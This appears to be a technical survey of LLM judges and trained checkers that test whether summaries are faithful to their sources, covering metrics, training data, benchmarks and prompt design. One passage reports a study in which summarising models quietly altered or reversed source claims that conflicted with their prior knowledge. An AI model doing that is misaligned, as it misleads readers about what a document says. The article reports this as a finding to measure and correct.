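# LLM Judges and Specialised Checkers for Summary Faithfulness: Accuracy, Calibration, Transfer and Cost

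## What a faithfulness check has to decide

A summary is faithful when its source supports everything in it. Large language models (LLMs) now summarise news stories, meetings and medical notes, and the source supports most, but not all, of the sentences they write. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 summary sentences by hand and judged about 15% of them unfaithful. The share was 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Finding unfaithful sentences requires checking the source, which is slow. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, spent about four minutes on each of the doubtful cases they reviewed.

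Two kinds of software make the comparison automatically. An LLM judge is a general language model that is given the source and a piece of the summary in a prompt and asked whether the source supports that piece. A specialised checker is a model, usually far smaller, trained to make this decision. *AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) and *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) each describe a specialised checker of the same name.

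### The task

A faithfulness check takes a source, which is one or more documents, and a claim, which is usually a single sentence of the summary. It labels the claim supported if the source supports everything in it, and unsupported otherwise. Tang and colleagues write this as a function M(D, c) that returns 1 if document D supports claim c and 0 if it doesn't. When a claim comes with several documents, they take the highest value, so one document that supports the whole claim is enough.

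For simplicity, they assume that no claim needs evidence combined from separate documents and that each sentence can be understood without the ones before it. The second assumption is false for a sentence that opens with "he" or "this", but they found that rewriting such sentences to stand alone did not improve results on their data.

A claim is "unsupported" if the source contradicts it or leaves it open. Research on textual entailment, the older problem of deciding whether one text follows from another, labels these cases "contradiction" and "neutral" respectively. *MiniCheck* merges them because contradictions are rare in its data, and Seo and colleagues merge them too. Merging them loses little if the aim is only to catch unsupported sentences.

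A summary claim is supported if it follows from the source, even if the wording differs. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an article reports that the city of Eugene was awarded the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, and mentions that Osaka got the 2007 event the same way. The article supports a summary sentence stating that this was not the first time, although it never puts it in those words.

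### Faithful and true

That test compares the summary only with its source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a passage stating that water has a smell. A faithfulness checker should reject a summary of that passage containing "water is odorless", which is true but unsupported by the passage. It should accept a summary stating that water has a smell, even though that is false, because the passage supports it.

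*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary and a journalist's summary both dated the election to 2016, which is correct but does not appear in the article.

Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may add information from outside the source if it is factual and improves the summary, though they noted that the field had no consensus. Their argument had little practical weight at the time, because over 90% of what their systems added was wrong. Newer models do better. In the sample of Ding and colleagues, 12% of sentences were fabrications and another 9% followed from the source only with outside knowledge, so roughly two in five of the sentences that went beyond the source without contradicting it were sound. The case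 for tolerating additions is therefore stronger than it was in 2020, but a user who wants to tolerate them is asking a different question and has to word it differently.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured the effect of confusing faithfulness with factual correctness. A person labelled 900 model-written answers to quiz questions for factual correctness, and LLM judges then labelled the same answers. Judges with a faithfulness-style prompt tended to mark correct answers as hallucinations when the answers included true details that were missing from the short reference answer. Using a prompt about factual correctness instead improved agreement with the human labels for most combinations of judge and answering model. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, a web page by the MiniCheck team, also distinguishes checking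 against documents from testing whether a model gets facts right from memory.

Summarisers also make the opposite mistake of correcting the source without saying so. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what the models had learned in one version and conflicted with it in the other. When simply asked for a summary, every model they tested reported the conflicting claim faithfully less often than the agreeing one, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some summaries stated the opposite of the source with no sign of a change. Such a summary misleads readers about what the document contains, even if the new claim is true.

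Careful people disagree about borderline cases. In the dataset from Ding and colleagues, one article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. People who follow golf will call this a paraphrase because they know the Masters winner receives a green jacket, but other readers will find it unsupported because the article doesn't mention the Masters. Ding and colleagues gave such sentences a separate label, but most benchmarks have only "faithful" and "unfaithful", so their labels for these cases depend on what the annotator happened to know.

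### One sentence, four facts

Most errors are harder to notice than a wrong statement about water. *MiniCheck* discusses an interview in which one speaker, Lin, says that some airlines will blame factors outside their control, "like weather and now labor problems". The other, Trippler, answers "I believe those are in their control", then adds "Weather, I understand" and tells the airlines to get their labour problems in order. According to the summary sentence, some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree".

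Splitting the summary into separate facts shows that the interview doesn't support all of them, although the summary reads well and every part of it seems to have a counterpart there.

| Fact asserted by the sentence | Evidence in the interview | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control | Lin's remark names weather | Supported |
| Some airlines argue that labour problems are beyond their control | Lin's remark names labour problems | Supported |
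| Experts disagree about weather | Trippler concedes the point | Unsupported |
| Experts disagree about labour problems | Trippler tells the airlines to fix them | Supported |

Three facts out of four are fine, and the sentence is still unsupported. The fault sits in "but experts disagree", which applies to weather as much as to labour. Trippler's first reply, taken alone, would even bear it out. Only the next few words withdraw half of it. To get this right a checker has to test each fact, although the sentence does not list them one by one, and it has to read neighbouring lines of the source together. Tang and colleagues argue that earlier specialised checkers were weak at both. (A very strict reader might also object to the plural "experts", since the quoted lines contain a single dissenter. The paper objects only to the weather.)

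### From claims to whole summaries

One unsupported claim makes a whole summary unfaithful, just as it does the airline sentence. If each sentence scores 1 or 0, the summary's score is therefore the lowest sentence score. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of a three-sentence summary with one error. The summary fails because its lowest score is 0, even though its mean of 0.67 looks like a pass.

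Some tools don't follow the strict rule. Zha and colleagues designed AlignScore to average sentence scores so that one bad sentence would not dominate the result. Averaging suits a user who wants to rank summaries by quality, but a user who wants to block any summary containing an error should score each sentence separately and use the lowest score.

Human annotators also tend to judge a summary by the average of its sentences rather than by its worst one. Zhang and colleagues had five LLM judges label individual sentences in four benchmarks and compared the results with the single label that people had given each summary. On two benchmarks, the human label tracked the mean of the sentence labels more closely than the minimum for all five judges; on the other two, it did so for three of the five. Zhang and colleagues then reread sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries that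 people had passed. In one benchmark, 24 of 27 were unsupported. These sentences were chosen because they were likely to be wrong, so the figure doesn't estimate how often human labels are wrong, but some summaries labelled "faithful" do contain plain errors.

The strict rule also turns small error rates per sentence into larger ones per summary. Ding and colleagues' summaries average about five sentences. If 6% of sentences are unfaithful and the errors fall independently, 27% of five-sentence summaries (1 − 0.94⁵) contain at least one unfaithful sentence. The checker's mistakes compound in the same way. A checker that correctly accepts 90% of supported sentences passes a flawless five-sentence summary only 59% of the time, again assuming independence.

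### Measuring a checker

To find out how good a checker is, researchers run it on claims that people have already labelled and count four outcomes. Suppose a test set has 1,000 claims, of which the source supports 900, and a checker produces these counts:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Unsupported claims | 30 | 70 | 100 |

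The true positive rate is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, here 810/900 = 0.90. The true negative rate is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, here 70/100 = 0.70. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, here 0.80.

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 is twice the number of claims that correctly received that label, divided by that doubled count plus the errors of both kinds. This gives 1,620/(1,620 + 30 + 90) = 0.93 for "supported" and 140/(140 + 30 + 90) = 0.54 for "unsupported", so macro F1 is 0.73.

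Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, which here is (810 + 70)/1,000 = 0.88. A program that accepts everything without reading it scores higher, at 0.90. The table below compares the two and adds the same checker's results on a test set with 500 claims of each label.

| Measure | Checker, 900/100 | Accept everything, 900/100 | Same checker, 500/500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
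| True positive rate | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| True negative rate | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Macro F1 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

A split of 900 supported claims to 100 unsupported ones is realistic. In LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools human-labelled claims from older datasets, Tang and colleagues count 10% unsupported claims in one set of news summaries and 19% in a set of meeting summaries. In a set of model-written reasoning steps the share is 77%, so a program that rejects everything would be 77% accurate. Balanced accuracy gives 0.50, the same as random guessing, to a program that rejects everything and to one that accepts everything.

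Macro F1 also exposes the lazy program, but it depends on the mix of labels, so in the last column the score rises from 0.73 to 0.80 although the checker has not changed. Seo and colleagues, who use macro F1, started from a set with equal numbers of both labels, which keeps the problem small within their study. Comparing their figures with macro F1 from an unbalanced test set would be a mistake.

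The choice of measure can change which judge scores higher. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that screened 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses; the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge scores higher on plain accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and macro F1 (0.71 against 0.68), but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). *Balanced Accuracy* calls the first judge better, which is right for the paper's purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. Someone who pays a person to review every alarm could reasonably prefer the second, since the first catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms.

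*FaithBench* shows the same reversal between an LLM judge and a specialised checker. Bao and colleagues chose its summaries because existing detectors disagreed about them. GPT-4-Turbo as a judge beat one version of MiniCheck on balanced accuracy, 57.7% to 55.0%, but MiniCheck won on macro F1, 54.9% to 43.6%. Either could be reported as the better checker, depending on the metric, though both are close to guessing on such hard material.

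All of these measures need yes-or-no verdicts. Most specialised checkers produce a score, and the user accepts claims above some threshold, but choosing that threshold is a separate problem. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a single threshold. The curve plots the share of supported claims accepted (the true positive rate) against the share of unsupported claims accepted, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly drawn supported claim scores higher than a randomly drawn unsupported one, with ties counting half. For example, if three supported claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unsupported claims score 0.6 and 0.1, the supported claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

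For a checker that gives only yes or no, AUROC and balanced accuracy are the same number. In the example with 900 and 100 claims, a random pair of one faithful and one unfaithful claim is ranked correctly with probability 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 and tied with probability 0.34, and 0.63 plus half of 0.34 is 0.80. For a checker that gives scores, the two can differ widely. It may rank claims almost perfectly but accept nearly all of them at its default threshold, which gives a high AUROC and a balanced accuracy close to 0.50. Balanced accuracy therefore measures performance at the threshold in use, while AUROC indicates what the checker could achieve with a well-chosen one.

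## How AlignScore, MiniCheck and later specialised checkers work

Training a checker takes many labelled claims, but few have been labelled by hand. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) put the usual size of a hand-labelled dataset at about two thousand summaries or fewer. Developers have therefore taken training data from related language tasks or, more recently, generated it with large language models. Much of the difference between checkers is in this training data.

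### Entailment and question answering

Laban and colleagues adapted textual entailment models to check summaries. Entailment datasets mostly pair single sentences, and models trained on them do badly on whole documents. In one example, such a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence document supported a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

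The SummaC checker avoids this by splitting both texts into sentences. It runs the entailment model on every pair of source and summary sentences, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages the results. In the same example, the highest scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67, and the lowest score belongs to the unfaithful sentence. However, SummaC never considers two source sentences together, so it can miss support that depends on both.

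Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, used questions instead. Their toy source reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." The summary says that the Knicks beat the Bucks. The checker works in four steps:

1. It selects a noun phrase from the summary, here "the Bucks".
2. One model writes a question that this phrase answers: "Who did the Knicks beat?"
3. Another model answers the question from the source: "the Rockets".
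4. A third model scores how well the two answers match, here 0.20.

The summary's score is the average over all its questions, and a question that cannot be answered from the source counts as 0. An entailment checker also catches this error, since the summary's support score is at most 0.08 against either source sentence, but the questions also show where the error is. A badly worded question can make a faithful summary fail, so QAFactEval first discards any question that cannot be answered from the summary itself. Fabbri and colleagues got their best results by combining question answering with entailment.

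### AlignScore

Zha and colleagues thought that checkers built on one of these tasks were trained on too narrow a range of text. They defined a more general relation called alignment. Text *b* aligns with text *a* if *a* contains all the information in *b* and *b* does not contradict *a*. Many existing datasets can be rewritten to fit this definition. In a question-answering dataset, for example, a model merges each question and answer into one statement, which aligns with the passage if the answer is right.

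The training set combines 15 datasets from seven tasks: entailment, fact verification, paraphrase, sentence similarity, question answering, information retrieval and summarisation. Zha and colleagues took at most 500,000 examples from each dataset, 4.7 million in all.

AlignScore is built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that encodes text but does not write it, and comes in two sizes, with 125 million and 355 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). RoBERTa reads the two texts joined together, and its output goes to three small output layers. One chooses between "aligned", "contradict" and "neutral", another chooses between "aligned" and "not aligned", and the third gives a number for the degree of similarity. Having three layers lets each training dataset keep its own kind of label. To check summaries, AlignScore uses only the first layer's probability for "aligned".

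RoBERTa can read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, which is less than many news articles. AlignScore therefore splits the source at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 350 tokens, and splits the summary into sentences. It then computes

AlignScore(*o*, *l*) = mean over *j* of [ max over *i* of alignment(*o*ᵢ, *l*ⱼ) ],

where the *o*ᵢ are the chunks of source *o* and the *l*ⱼ are the sentences of summary *l*. Each sentence gets the score of the chunk that supports it best, and the summary gets the average.

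Suppose a source of about 1,000 tokens makes three chunks and the summary has three sentences. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk 1 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Chunk 2 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Chunk 3 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Highest | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.11 |

The score is (0.97 + 0.91 + 0.11)/3 = 0.66. At a threshold of 0.5 the summary passes, although no chunk supports its third sentence.

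Zha and colleagues tested several of these choices on the smaller model. Splitting the source into chunks worked better than splitting it into single sentences or leaving it whole. They also retrained the model about seven times, leaving out one kind of data each time. Leaving out question answering lowered performance most, followed by fact verification. Leaving out entailment, the task SummaC is based on, improved results on most benchmarks.

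The AlignScore paper suggests that entailment texts may be too short to be good training data. In SNLI, one of the entailment datasets, the two texts in a pair average 13 and 7 words, whereas passages in the reading-comprehension dataset RACE average 273. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate length, because the entailment data also included a large set of documents averaging 285 words.

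### MiniCheck

*MiniCheck* addresses two faults of earlier checkers, which overlook single facts inside a claim and have difficulty combining sentences of the source. It uses two procedures to write a small set of synthetic examples that are hard to label correctly without checking each fact and combining source sentences.

The first, claim to document, starts from a claim written by a person. An invented example is "Ana Ruiz designed the museum, which opened in Mayor Cole's first term."

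1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts: Ruiz designed the museum, and the museum opened in Cole's first term.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when combined. For the second fact these could be "The museum opened in May 2011" and "Cole's first term ran from 2010 to 2014".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all these sentences in its own words, without drawing the conclusion. This document supports the claim.
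4. GPT-4 writes more documents in the same way, each time leaving out one sentence of one pair. These documents probably do not support the claim.
5. The facts are recombined into every possible smaller claim, and each of these gets a label for each document.

Step 4 produces hard negatives, which are unsupported examples that look supported. Without the sentence about Cole's term, the document still describes the museum and its architect and gives the opening date. It contradicts nothing in the claim and contains most of the claim's words. A model that only matches topics and names will label the claim as supported. To label it correctly, a model has to detect that the information about Cole's term is missing.

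Sometimes the deleted sentence was redundant, and the fact still follows from the remaining text. GPT-4 therefore checks whether the fact follows from the other sentence of its pair together with the claim's other facts, and the procedure drops the document if it does. The check uses only these few short sentences because GPT-4 is more reliable on them than on a full document.

Step 5 prevents a model from predicting the label from the document or the claim alone. The document without Cole's dates still supports "Ruiz designed the museum" but not the full claim, while other documents do support the full claim. The document and the full claim therefore each appear with both labels.

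Documents written by GPT-4 to order differ from real ones, so the second procedure, document to claim, starts from documents written by people.

1. It divides a document into three chunks of about equal length, and GPT-4 summarises each in one sentence. Tang and colleagues assume that these sentences are faithful, because language models rarely make mistakes on such short texts.
2. It splits each summary sentence into facts and recombines them into smaller claims, as before.
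3. It deletes the sentences of the chunk one at a time. After each deletion, an automatic entailment check decides which facts the rest of the chunk still supports. A claim counts as supported only if all its facts do.
4. It also checks the facts against the other two chunks, since documents often repeat important information in different words.

Each procedure supplied about 7,000 examples. The documents are short, averaging 189 words in the first set and 164 in the second. Unsupported claims make up 42% of the first set and 65% of the second.

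To check the automatic labels, three of the authors labelled 40 examples from each set and settled disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched the agreed labels in 80% of cases for claim to document and 78% for document to claim, while the individual annotators averaged 85% and 88%. Many of the mismatches are debatable. For example, one claim is that a woman lived with a man and later married him in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge, but according to the document the couple were there only after the wedding.

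Tang and colleagues combined these 14,000 synthetic examples with 21,000 from ANLI, an entailment dataset whose examples people wrote to fool entailment models. They chose only examples that had fooled the models. They trained two checkers on all 35,000 examples: one based on DeBERTa, which they list at 355 million parameters, and one based on Flan-T5, with 770 million. For a third, they took the trained 355-million-parameter AlignScore model and trained it further on only the synthetic examples. All three checkers score each claim and by default accept it if the score is above 0.5.

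### What the synthetic examples add

Tang and colleagues retrained the Flan-T5 version on parts of the data and measured balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact. They also trained the same base model on all of ANLI.

| Training data | Examples | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI selection and both synthetic sets | 35,000 | 74.7% |
| ANLI selection and document to claim | 28,000 | 72.7% |
| ANLI selection and claim to document | 28,000 | 71.5% |
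| ANLI selection only | 21,000 | 59.9% |
| All of ANLI | 163,000 | 61.4% |

Adding either synthetic set to the ANLI selection raises the score by about 12 points, whereas using nearly eight times as much ANLI data raises it by 1.5. AlignScore, which had already been trained on millions of other examples, rose from 70.4% to 72.7% after training on the synthetic ones.

The 15-point gap between the first and fourth rows overstates the benefit of the synthetic data, because these results use a fixed threshold of 0.5. With a threshold tuned for each dataset, the model trained on the ANLI selection reaches 69.1% and the full MiniCheck 75.1%, a gap of 6 points. More than half of the original gap therefore came from the choice of threshold, which a user with some labelled data could have corrected without retraining.

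The elaborate procedures seem to matter. Tang and colleagues tried simpler ones, in which GPT-4 directly wrote supporting and non-supporting documents for a claim, or inserted errors into summary sentences. Models trained on 7,000 of these examples did poorly on held-out examples from the full procedures, and one did worse than guessing. This test favours models trained on the full procedures. But a model trained only on claim-to-document examples also beat the older checkers on document-to-claim examples, and vice versa, so the models had learned more than the quirks of one procedure.

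### Claims that join several facts

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, asked whether MiniCheck's synthetic claims were as complicated as real ones. They used GPT-4o to turn each source into a graph whose nodes are people, places and things and whose links are the relations between them. A claim's number of hops is the number of connected links it draws on. For example, "Ruiz designed the museum" needs one hop, while "Ruiz designed a museum in the town where Cole was mayor" needs at least two.

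Of MiniCheck's synthetic document-to-claim examples, 71% needed one hop. In real output from language models, the share was 43% for news summaries and 51% for answers to questions. About 21% of the news-summary claims needed three or more hops, compared with 6% of the synthetic claims.

To fill the gap, Lei and colleagues reversed the process. They picked a chain of three or four links from a document's graph and had GPT-4o write a claim covering the whole chain, which gave a supported example. GPT-4o then removed one of the chain's relations from the document to make an unsupported example. They made 2,068 examples this way. Another 14,646 came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two question-answering datasets whose questions require combining facts, with each question and answer rewritten as a statement.

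In MiniCheck's procedures a language model often decides whether a claim is supported, whereas here the label follows from how the example was made. The accuracy of the labels therefore doesn't depend directly on how well a language model judges support. GPT-4o can still make mistakes, for instance by leaving a trace of the relation it was supposed to delete.

Lei and colleagues added these examples to MiniCheck's data and trained the same three base models. Removing the new examples lowered balanced accuracy by 1.9 points with RoBERTa, 3.1 with DeBERTa and 1.3 with Flan-T5. Removing only one of the two kinds lowered it by between 0.1 and 1.1 points. They ran each experiment once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

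Lei and colleagues tested how often checkers accept a claim for the wrong reason. They took supported claims that need at least two sentences of evidence, then deleted enough evidence from the source that it no longer supported the claims. A checker passes if it accepts the claim with the full source and rejects it with the reduced one.

| Checker | Passes both halves | Of the claims accepted at first, share rejected after the deletion |
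|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 14% | 18% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 24% | 34% |
| FactCG, RoBERTa | 24% | 54% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 27% | 38% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa | 34% | 45% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 29% | 37% |
| FactCG, Flan-T5 | 32% | 46% |

AlignScore still accepts 82% of the claims it accepted before, even though the source no longer supports them. MiniCheck and FactCG do better, as expected, because they were trained on documents with missing evidence. The best-looking result, 54% for FactCG with RoBERTa, is misleading because this version accepts only about 45% of supported claims to begin with (the first column divided by the second), compared with 71% for the matching MiniCheck. The DeBERTa version of FactCG is a real improvement, since it accepts slightly more supported claims than the matching MiniCheck and rejects more after the deletion, but it still fails the test on two claims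 out of three.

### Language models as specialised checkers

The next step was Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which Bespoke Labs fine-tuned from InternLM2.5-7B-chat, a general chat model with 7 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. The training set again has 21,000 ANLI examples and 14,000 synthetic ones, half from each MiniCheck procedure, but Llama 3.1 405B wrote the synthetic part. (Seo and colleagues give the two counts the other way round.) Bespoke Labs also selected the examples with methods it keeps private.

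This checker works much like an LLM judge. In the instructions from Ollama, a distributor of downloadable models, the user fills in a prompt with a document and a claim, and the model replies "Yes" or "No". Documents of up to 32,000 tokens don't need to be split into chunks. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* credits the model's strong results to the selection of training data, which may be right. Model size may also contribute, since the base model is nine times the size of the largest earlier MiniCheck, and no published comparison separates the two effects.

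Seo and colleagues published the training data for their checker, ClearCheck. It uses Llama 3.1 8B and was trained on 57,000 ANLI examples plus 25,200 synthetic multi-hop examples, which require combining facts from several articles. To make the synthetic examples, a language model extracts a fact from a Wikipedia article, such as "Computers can execute programs". It then writes a related question, "What is a computer program?", and answers it from another article. After a few rounds, the model combines the facts into one statement. Removing some of the articles or changing a detail of the statement makes an unsupported example.

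ClearCheck is trained on two responses to each example, both written by Llama 3.1 405B. One gives only the verdict and the other gives reasoning before the verdict, so the user can choose either format. On ClearFacts, the cleaned benchmark by Seo and colleagues, both formats score 83.8 in macro F1. Writing out the reasoning therefore doesn't improve the verdicts, although it lets a person see where one went wrong. Training on the reasoning does seem to help, since a version trained only on verdicts scored 80.9.

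The multi-hop examples raised the overall score from 81.1 to 83.8, but the gain varied widely by dataset. It was 7.5 points on CoverBench, which includes claims about tables and other complex formats, and 5.4 on HoVer, which tests multi-hop claims about Wikipedia. It was only 0.3 on the LLM-AggreFact datasets, which include all the summaries, so the examples would make little difference to someone checking ordinary news summaries.

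### Training on explanations

ClearCheck's reasoning is a by-product that nobody selected for quality. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, set out to train a checker whose explanations are useful in themselves. They started from FactCG's 52,000 examples and the same Llama 3.1 8B, and used DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a large reasoning model, to write reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for the examples in the first stage of training. Three filters then removed weak examples:

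- The teacher's verdict has to match the label in the dataset.
- The explanation has to make the correct label more probable to Llama 3.1 8B than it was without the explanation.
- The example, placed in a prompt as a worked example, has to make the correct label more probable on at least half of a varied set of test cases. This keeps the data from narrowing to one type of claim.

Filtering cut the total training data to 28,000 examples. The first filter probably removes many wrong labels inherited from MiniCheck, but it also removes hard examples that the teacher got wrong. Si and colleagues added the third filter partly for that reason.

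The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each example and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A response earns one point for the correct verdict, one for the correct format and one if a weaker model, an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B, reaches the correct verdict after reading the source, the claim and the explanation. The third point rewards clarity without the cost of human graders, but an explanation that just asserts the right answer with confidence might earn it too.

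Si and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested each version on 12 datasets. GPT-4.1 graded the explanations for the claims that a version had labelled correctly.

| Version | Macro F1 | Explanation grade |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 56.3 | 71.9 |
| Trained on the 52,000 labels only | 79.1 | – |
| FaithLens without any filters | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| FaithLens without reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
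| FaithLens without the point for explanations | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Full FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |

Rewarding FaithLens for its explanations mostly improves the explanations and adds little to accuracy. In a separate comparison on 120 examples, human raters found FaithLens's explanations more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% and less informative in 12%. For readability, they preferred GPT-4o's slightly more often.

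FactCG, in the second row of the table, used the same 52,000 training examples with a model less than a tenth of the size, and it scores 78.2 on the same test. Training a much larger model on those labels added less than one point, while the explanations, filters and reinforcement learning added another seven.

| Checker | Base model | Training examples | Language model that supplied examples or reasoning | Output |
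|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | RoBERTa, up to 355M | 4.7 million | None of the large chat models | Score |
| MiniCheck | Flan-T5, 770M (largest) | 35,000 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Score |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | InternLM2.5, 7B | 35,000 | Llama 3.1 405B | Yes or no |
| FactCG | DeBERTa, under 500M (best version) | 52,000 | GPT-4o, plus MiniCheck's data | Score |
| ClearCheck | Llama 3.1, 8B | 82,200 | Llama 3.1 405B | Verdict, with reasoning if wanted |
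| FaithLens | Llama 3.1, 8B | 28,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, plus FactCG's data | Reasoning, explanation and verdict |

In 2023, specialised checkers and LLM judges were different kinds of program. AlignScore could not follow instructions or generate text, and its training data came from existing datasets. The newest checkers are general language models with extra training, and larger language models wrote much of the data for that training. Llama 3.1 8B has been used as both a judge and a checker, scoring 56.3 as an LLM judge with only a prompt and 86.4 after its training as FaithLens.

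## How to set up a language model as judge

Training fixes what a specialised checker returns and how strict it is. With an LLM judge the user decides both in the prompt, and the choice can move the score by several points. A basic prompt might read like this:

> Below are a source and one sentence from a summary of it. The earlier sentences of the summary are there only to show what words like "she" or "this" refer to.
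>
> 1. List every fact that the sentence states, including names, numbers, dates and who did what.
> 2. After each fact, copy the words of the source that support it, or write "none".
> 3. Use only the source. A fact that is true but missing from the source has no support. The wording may differ if the meaning follows from the source.
> 4. On the last line, write SUPPORTED if every fact has support, and UNSUPPORTED otherwise.
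>
> Source: (text)
>
> Earlier sentences: (text)
>
> Sentence to check: (text)

No published study has tested this exact wording. Step 1 is there because judges often skip details. Seo and colleagues sorted 68 wrong verdicts by LLM judges and found that the judge had missed a detail of the claim in 47% of them and misread the evidence in another 37%. Step 3 sets the strictness, which differs a good deal between published prompts. Seo and colleagues used one prompt that accepts a claim if the document strongly implies it, and another that rejects a claim if any of its information is missing.

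### One sentence or the whole summary

A judge can check a summary in one call or claim by claim. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested both methods in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, using four sets of human-labelled summaries. For the claim-by-claim method, Llama 3.3 70B split the sentences into claims and the judge checked the list. They checked whole summaries with two prompts, one that asks for an answer in JSON (a structured data format) and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The figures are balanced accuracy, averaged over the four sets.

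| Judge | Separate claims | Whole summary, JSON prompt | Whole summary, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 72.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.8% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.4% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% |

The two OpenAI models scored 3 to 4 points higher on whole summaries than on short claims, while the small Llama scored 9 points lower. A weak judge probably has trouble processing a long summary, and short claims help it. Prompt wording also matters, since Qwen 2.5 72B gained 8 points when only its whole-summary prompt changed.

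This doesn't prove that strong judges are better at finding errors in whole summaries. The prompts differ between columns, and in the first column a false alarm on any one claim fails the summary, so mistakes add up. The labels may also favour the whole-summary approach. Zhang and colleagues found that people sometimes pass a summary that contains one bad sentence, and a judge that reads the whole summary may be lenient in the same way.

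For a pass-or-fail decision with a strong judge, one call per summary is a reasonable and cheap start. Checking each sentence separately takes more calls, and each must include the source again, but it shows which sentence to fix.

### Splitting and rewriting sentences

Some systems also prepare each sentence before giving it to the judge. Decomposition splits a sentence into atomic facts, such as the four in the airline example, and the sentence passes only if the judge accepts every fact. Decontextualisation rewrites a sentence so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "he" with a name.

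Neither has helped much. *MiniCheck* tested both with GPT-4 on LLM-AggreFact, and Si and colleagues repeated the test with newer judges on 12 datasets. The first row of the table gives balanced accuracy and the others macro F1, so only comparisons within a row are valid.

| Judge | Sentence as written | Split into facts | Rewritten to stand alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 75.3 |
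| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 76.6 | 76.1 |
| o1 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| o3 | 82.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 85.9 | 86.0 |

Splitting claims into separate facts never improved a judge's score by more than half a point, and it made the strongest judge slightly worse. In *MiniCheck*, splitting raised the cost of checking about 13,000 claims from $107 to $212, because a typical claim contains two to four facts and each needs its own check. Rewriting the claims raised the cost from $107 to $161.

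Splitting also lets errors compound across facts, as they do across the sentences of a summary. A judge that accepts 95% of supported facts accepts only 86% of supported three-fact sentences (0.95³, if its errors are independent). A capable judge can check all the facts in a sentence in one call, as in step 1 of the sample prompt, which avoids the cost of separate calls. Splitting is still useful when someone has to search for evidence for each fact, but a summary needs no search because its source is already available.

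The evidence on rewriting is weaker than the table suggests. GPT-4 changed a third of the sentences in the two dialogue-summary datasets of *MiniCheck* and the average score didn't change, perhaps because judges can usually infer who "he" is. But Si and colleagues used data from which Seo and colleagues had already removed claims that are unclear on their own, such as "He supported moving cameras from current locations," so rewriting had little left to fix. In a sample of 100 sentences from each dialogue-summary dataset, that filter rejected 71. Real summaries contain many such sentences, and including the summary's earlier sentences in the prompt is a cheap precaution.

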